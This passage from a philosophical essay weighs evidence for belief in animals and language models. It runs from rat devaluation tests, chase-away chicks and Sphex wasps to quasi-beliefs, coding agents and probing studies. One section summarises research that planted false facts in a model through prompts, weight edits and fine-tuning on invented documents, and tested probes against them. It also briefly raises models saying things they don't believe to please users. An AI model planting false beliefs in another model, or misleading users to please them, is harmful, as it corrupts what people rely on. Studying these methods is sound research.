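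People may find it easy to override a habit in a laboratory, especially when an experimenter has just told them that the shock is off. Or the tests may be too insensitive to detect habits. De Wit and colleagues also point out that a person who keeps responding for something worthless may have a strong habit, or may just be bad at acting on goals. These problems make it risky to infer from a failed devaluation test that someone's action is a habit. They matter less when someone passes, because a person who stops pressing only the disconnected pedal has still taken account of what each pedal does.

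### Chicks that chase their food away

Walking up to food looks like a clear case of acting on a belief, since the animal seems to know that walking will bring it closer. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built a runway in which walking towards the food did not bring the animal closer. He tested 40 hungry chicks with a food cup they already knew, starting when they were a few days old. A device with light sensors tracked each chick and moved the cup in the direction the chick walked.

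For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If the cup was 20 centimetres ahead and the chick walked 5 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 10 centimetres and ended up 25 centimetres away. If the chick walked 5 centimetres away from the cup, the cup followed it for 10 centimetres and ended up 15 centimetres away. These chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it. For the other half, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so walking towards it worked, but slowly.

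Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute to reach the cup.

| What moved | Cup moves twice as far as the chick | Cup moves half as far |
|---|---|---|
| **The cup and all the visible surroundings** | Reached on 22% of trials | Reached on 94% |
| **The cup alone** | Reached on 35% of trials | Reached on 99% |

Most chicks in the reversed runway repeatedly chased the cup away, some so fast that they slipped and fell. Their failure to reach the food was not due to weakness or lack of interest, since all four groups reached it on at least 96 per cent of trials when Hershberger switched the device off on the last day.

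Heyes and Dickinson take such results to show that approach behaviour fails the belief criterion. If the chicks had approached because they believed that this would get them food, a hundred trials should have taught them otherwise. Hershberger thought that a chick selects what it wants to get nearer to, and its legs then respond automatically to the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. He still spoke of intentions, but on his account too, the chick doesn't choose its steps because of what it believes they will achieve.

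The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks did reach the food on about 30 per cent of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson replied by citing the record of a pigeon over 40 trials. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal always came before food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then arranged for any peck to cancel the food. The pecking died away because the signal no longer led to food. Once the bird stopped pecking, the food returned, and the bird began pecking again. This cycle happened twice. The bird resumed pecking because food had arrived when it wasn't pecking, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it believed that pecking brings food.

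The pigeon's record is the stronger evidence, because Hershberger's chicks had hardly walked anywhere before the experiment and some of them found ways to succeed. Chick No. 3 reached the cup on 54 of its last 60 trials by holding its head high and sidestepping until it was opposite a piece of glittery tape above the cup. Whenever it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away like the others. The other chicks might have known that approaching the cup drove it away and still been unable to stop. People who trace a shape while watching their hand in a mirror know that the mirror reverses it, but at first they still push the pencil the wrong way. The experiment shows that a chick's ordinary approach doesn't depend on a belief about the effects of walking, but it can't show that the chick has no such belief.

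### The wasp in the story and the wasp in the field

Philosophers often illustrate mindless regularity with a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. According to the story, one wasp did this forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is merely mechanical.

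*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the example to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions by a single wasp, but also that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham saw a related wasp give up the check on the fifth trial one day and after four moves on the next. A popular science book of 1931 gave both findings in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose 1963 version philosophers have quoted ever since, apparently took the story from that book and left out the Peckhams.

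Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times, to different places around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit inside the burrow all 15 times, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. She suggested that repeating the visit might make sense because prey easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in from the wrong position. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps go inside to turn round, so the "inspection" may not be one at all. Keijzer concludes that the story is misleadingly one-sided.

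The corrected record doesn't show that the wasps have beliefs. A wasp that skips the visit on the fifth trial may have learned something about her situation, or the urge to go inside may just have weakened with repetition. Moving the cricket doesn't test what she thinks the visit achieves or what she wants from it.

A 1941 study by the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his wife, which Keijzer describes, is more informative. Their wasps kept several nests at once and visited each one before bringing it more caterpillars. The researchers replaced the burrows with plaster nests so that they could change what a wasp found on her visit. The amount of food she brought later depended on what she had found, and the effect could last until the next day. So these wasps stored information about a particular nest and used it hours later. It is still unclear whether they would meet the desire criterion,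 because the researchers didn't try to change what the wasps wanted.

### Belief, or only sensitivity to consequences?

Some psychologists accept all the results with rats but doubt that they reveal beliefs. They might say that a rat that passes the devaluation test is merely sensitive to consequences. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* were sensitive to consequences in a simple way, because they pressed less once pressing had brought them the bad food. But in the extinction test, rats respond to a consequence that pressing has never had, and a direct link from seeing the lever to pressing it can't produce that response.

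A sufficiently rich associative mechanism might also produce behaviour that looks guided by beliefs. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* presents a computer model in which the sight of a lever activates a representation of the food it delivers. The activation is stronger or weaker depending on whether the animal is hungry or full, and it biases which action the animal chooses. *What can associative learning do for planning?* uses a learning model to simulate two experiments that had seemed to show planning, one with orangutans and bonobos and one with ravens. The model reproduced the main patterns, so the paper's author concludes that we can't rule out associative learning as the explanation.

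If the first of these models is right, a rat could pass the devaluation test without believing that *pressing* produces food. The lever makes the rat think of food, and if the food now disgusts it, it may press less. The pigeon had this kind of link between signal and food, and it pecked in a way that made no sense as a means of getting fed. So an experimenter can't rely on devaluation alone to show that an animal meets the belief criterion. She could combine it with contingency degradation, or use a single lever that gives pellets when the rat pushes it left and sugar when it pushes right. The lever would then remind the rat of both foods. If the rat stopped pushing left after the pellets had made it sick but kept pushing right, it would have to know which movement produced which food.

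To pass this stricter test, a mechanism would need one state that registers what each movement leads to and another that registers how good the result is, and the two would have to combine to select the movement. Calling such a mechanism "associative" describes how it learned and does not deny that it meets the two criteria. Whether meeting them amounts to having beliefs depends partly on how much one requires of a belief. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, treats the two criteria as possibly "unnecessary theoretical overhead". *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) more cautiously calls representations of what is probable "belief-like" and representations of what is valuable "desire-like". A rat's behaviour at a lever also has only a little of the variety that Bennett's unity condition requires.

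Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an animal can have its own reasons for acting, and can be mistaken about them, even if those reasons are tied to one kind of situation and it can't use them to reason about anything else. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment fit this description fairly well. They used what they had learned about a food in one place to decide how hard to work for it in another, but the experiment didn't test whether they could use that knowledge in other ways.

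## What follows for language models?

Unlike a rat, which can't tell an experimenter what it expects a lever to do, a language model will produce a sentence about levers or almost anything else when asked. Its sentences read like those of someone who believes them, and developers trained it on an enormous amount of text by people who believed what they wrote.

### The same prompt, the same reply

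Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. After "The cat sat on the", for instance, "mat" gets a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The program that runs the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Users can often choose how the program picks each token. If it always takes the most probable one, the model gives almost exactly the same reply every time someone enters the same prompt. (Small differences remain because numerical rounding can vary between runs, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.) Anyone who has seen the reply once can predict it the next time.

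This is raw predictability, which is no evidence of belief. An untrained network, with its internal numbers set at random, also repeats itself under this setting, although its replies are gibberish. Repetition is about equally likely whether or not a model has beliefs. The forecaster doesn't need to know what the model takes to be true, since she is only replaying a recording.

Suppose that a reply runs to 100 tokens and that the most probable token at each step has a probability of 0.9. If the program now picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chance of getting the same reply again is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Switching to random sampling doesn't change anything the model learned in training, and it would be odd if the model lost its beliefs because a user made that switch. The model will still name Paris when asked for the capital of France, though the wording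 may vary. An observer who supposes that the model takes Paris to be the capital can also forecast its answers to questions they have never asked it, such as where the Japanese ambassador to France probably lives. Such forecasts could support attributing beliefs to the model.

### Quasi-beliefs

We can discuss such forecasts without deciding whether models really believe anything. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we can understand the models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definition: a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that *p*, according to an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists give the same account of belief itself. Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief", and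 leaves open whether a quasi-believer has real beliefs.

The untrained network's outputs are perfectly reproducible, but it has no quasi-beliefs worth mentioning, so reproducibility isn't enough even for quasi-beliefs. The definition also depends heavily on the word "appropriate", because if any scheme were allowed, the results of McGregor and colleagues would imply that every device has quasi-beliefs.

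Chalmers warns that even very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. His example is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with a map. We can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting to cover the floor, even though it may have no mental states at all.

Congdon objects that systems qualify for quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires too easily for these notions to be informative. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet talking to it is very different from talking to a modern model. He thinks we eventually have to find out whether a model has actual beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. He also points out that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse at once if a user tells it to play a villain, and he doubts that something so easily changed is a psychological state.

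The first complaint is that the term "quasi-belief" doesn't settle whether a model really has beliefs, but the term was designed to leave that question open. A programmer who wants to know whether a model takes itself to be writing for Windows or Linux can use the answer without a theory of belief. The second complaint is more serious, because attributing beliefs to a model may not predict much beyond the current prompt. Chalmers thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if a model is too inconsistent to have them on some subjects.

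### A name that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with the view that models have no beliefs. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares them to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. One objection is that models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answer it by imagining a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name, drawn at random from a collection of texts. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false and perhaps new, but it still means something because its words and structure come from people who meant something by them. A language model could write meaningful new text in a similar way without believing any of it.

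New names are harder to explain. Suppose a model writes a short poem, gives it the made-up title "Velquorin", and keeps using that title for the rest of the conversation. Nobody has used the word for this poem before, so it can't have inherited its reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald argue that we could easily explain such cases if models had beliefs, desires and intentions, including an intention to call the poem by that name. They conclude that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that models have them. They stress that this doesn't require models to be conscious or intelligent.

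By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's output has literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, which it can't plausibly have. On their view, "Velquorin" doesn't refer to the poem, so there is no reference to explain. The example will therefore persuade only people who already accept that the name refers.

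Both sides can at least check whether the model keeps using the name correctly. If it recites the right poem when someone asks for "Velquorin" twenty messages later, an observer who attributed the intention to it will have predicted this. But in human writing a title nearly always keeps referring to the same text, and a model that had only learned this pattern would also recite the right poem, so a few correct uses barely favour one explanation over the other.

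### Agents that write software

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) find a stronger case in coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and search the web. When a user asks for a new feature, the agent breaks the job into parts, writes code in several files, runs tests, and tries something else if they fail. An interpretationist would naturally say that the agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and an intention to carry out its current plan, which it often writes down as a list.

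This description can be tested in much the same way as the claims about rats. Suppose the agent has read a file containing a function named "load", and a colleague then renames the function "fetch" without leaving a note. Someone who keeps track of what the agent has read will expect it to use the old name, get an error and reopen the file, while someone who looks only at the current code will expect it to use the new name. If the first prediction kept succeeding across many such changes, we would have a reason to attribute false beliefs to the agent, and not just a habit of writing correct code.

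Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had already played as the second player. ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it asked for less as the second player if it had already played as the first. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory. This evidence is weak, because almost any earlier text in a conversation can change what a model writes next.

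### Borrowed goals, short memories and changes of wording

Goldstein and Levinstein don't think that coding agents settle the matter. One doubt is that an agent gets its goals from the user, so the desires we attribute to it may only restate the user's instructions. An employee also works towards goals that her manager sets, but she has desires of her own, such as wanting to be paid, which explain why she does so. It is unclear what would explain an agent's compliance in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that an agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of tendencies, produced by different stages of training and different instructions, with no clear order of priority among them.

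Another doubt is that an agent that starts every session with no memory of earlier ones can't build up a lasting set of beliefs. This seems less damaging, since a person with severe amnesia still believes that it is raining while she looks out of the window. Models also learn within a conversation, and often answer better after seeing a few examples. Developers can give them a longer memory too, as in the language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, which keep a running record of what they observe and consult their goals when deciding which new observations deserve attention. The record helps with the doubt about memory but not with the doubt about goals. One agent's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, for example, but that goal was part of the description it started with.

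Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat is instability. A slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. One reply they consider is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today doesn't share the goals of the one that wrote poetry yesterday. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

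Under the first reply, an observer can no longer forecast from one conversation to the next, but she can still make forecasts within a conversation, and there may be many of these. The second reply is riskier because if she can put every inconsistency down to lying, her story fits any behaviour, like the story about the animal and the eagle. She would need a separate way to find out what the model believes when it isn't trying to please.

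### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Researchers can read every number inside a model and change any of them, which nobody can do with a rat. But they need to know what they are looking for. In 2024 Levinstein and the philosopher Daniel Herrmann proposed four conditions for calling an inner state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is usually right about matters on which the model ought to be well informed.
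- Coherence: the states fit together, so that if the model represents a sentence as true, it represents the sentence's negation as false.
- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- Use: the model's output depends on the state.

Experiments from 2023 with the board game Othello show how to test for accuracy and use. Researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board, and it learned to produce mostly legal moves. They then trained a probe, a separate program like the one Arghal and colleagues used to reconstruct a map, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Using only these numbers, the probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. It was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, or about one square per board.

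This accuracy doesn't show that the model itself keeps track of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the position from that. So the researchers altered the activations to represent a different position. The model's predicted moves changed to suit it, which is good evidence that the model uses the represented position to make its predictions.

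In 2024 other researchers suggested that the model gets from the position to its moves by thousands of one-off rules instead of a few general principles. This makes its use of information about the board look less like reasoning, though the evidence that it represents the board still stands. Even on the most favourable reading, the experiments are evidence of something like belief, not desire, since a model that only predicts legal moves needn't want to win.

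In 2025 researchers traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, turns an input into an output. They found that it answers some questions by combining separately stored facts, and that it activates possible rhyming words before it writes the line of a poem that will end in one. A stored fact that a model can combine with others is more like the robot receptionist's record of where Anna is than like an entry in Block's table.

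### How deeply does a model hold a planted fact?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested belief by planting 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and seeing how far their effects spread. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. They compared three ways of planting a fact: stating it in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 versions; editing the model's internal numbers directly; and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

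A model that believed the claim about cakes should use it as well as repeat it. The researchers therefore asked models for code to run a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Both the prompted models and those trained on documents generally used the false claims, though less so when the claims were blatantly false. Direct editing mostly failed to produce this behaviour.

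The prompted and trained models responded differently when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the fact, while the trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. In this respect a prompted model is like the actor playing Othello, who drops the part when someone speaks to him as himself.

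*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get firmer beliefs from a prompt. The researchers trained a model on a few hundred invented documents for each of many facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. This worked better than prompting the original model. But the beliefs still gave way when someone pushed back over several turns, and they were weaker under pressure than those of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

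These results partly answer Congdon. He is right that one prompt can easily displace what another has put in place, but some beliefs planted by training survive instructions to reject them. These beliefs aren't always coherent, however. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text.

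Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal activations, using 200 ordinary questions, to tell true statements from false ones. The probe tended to classify the planted facts as true in both the prompted and the trained models, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the prompted models believed the planted facts, even though those models abandoned them when challenged.

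For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained new probes to tell false facts from true ones. They tested each probe on a fact it had not seen in training. The results for facts planted by documents depended on how plausible the facts were.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, in every case |
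| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | No, in three cases out of five |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually |
| A blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Usually |

The result in the first row is limited evidence, because even the unmodified model treated many of those claims as plausible. Detection does not prove disbelief either. The invented documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the researchers suspect that a probe may have detected this difference.

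### Should behaviour or inner workings decide?

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives behaviour a modest role, arguing that our everyday practice of attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires gives us some reason to attribute them to language models, though further evidence could overturn it. It recommends more caution about consciousness because there are stricter requirements on what a thing must be like to be conscious. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems.

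We should be wary of treating conversation as evidence of belief because developers train models to continue human text. We would expect a successful model to write like someone with beliefs whether or not it has any. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. For example, a model would continue a physics textbook better if it had some grasp of physics. That is plausible, but to find out whether a particular model represents the world, we have to test it on unfamiliar problems or examine its internal workings.

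Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. But researchers can have that access without understanding the states. According to The Decoder, Chalmers distinguishes finding a concept in a model, such as "bridge", from finding an attitude, such as the belief that the bridge is red. A probe that detects the concept doesn't show whether the model believes the bridge is red, wants it to be red, or is only processing a sentence about it.

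The experiments with planted facts suggest that neither behavioural nor internal evidence should always take priority. Persistent questioning exposed the prompted models when the ordinary probe didn't, and the stricter probes detected differences that behaviour had not revealed. Internal evidence is most valuable when researchers can change a state and see the output change as it should, as in the Othello board experiments. If they can only read the state, a varied set of behavioural tests may be more informative.

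Better experiments may not end the dispute. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces such disagreements to deeper ones about the nature of language and cognition. For example, someone who thinks Block's lookup machine would have beliefs doesn't need to look inside a language model to decide whether it has them, though looking might help her predict what it will do.

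### Why it matters for moral status

Goldstein and Levinstein give moral status as one reason to ask whether models have beliefs and desires. On desire-satisfaction theories of welfare, a being's life goes better when it gets what it wants and worse when it doesn't, so a thing without desires can't be harmed in this way. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a being may need more than desires to have welfare, perhaps including consciousness. But many philosophers think that nothing can have desires without beliefs, so a test for belief may help determine what we can harm.

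A test of raw predictability would be useless for this purpose, because an alarm clock would pass it. It would also make a model's moral status depend on how the program picks tokens, so a user could remove that status by asking for more varied replies. Quasi-desires are a better guide to behaviour, but having them is still too low a bar for moral status. A Roomba may quasi-desire to cover the floor, and hardly anyone thinks we wrong it by stopping it from doing so.

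If people misjudge whether language models have desires, they might make sacrifices for systems that want nothing, or ignore the desires of systems that have them. The number of beings involved could also be very large. Chalmers argues that what we talk to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the model or the computer it runs on. If he is right and such entities have welfare, then a person who opens two conversations with the same model is dealing with two beings whose desires may count.
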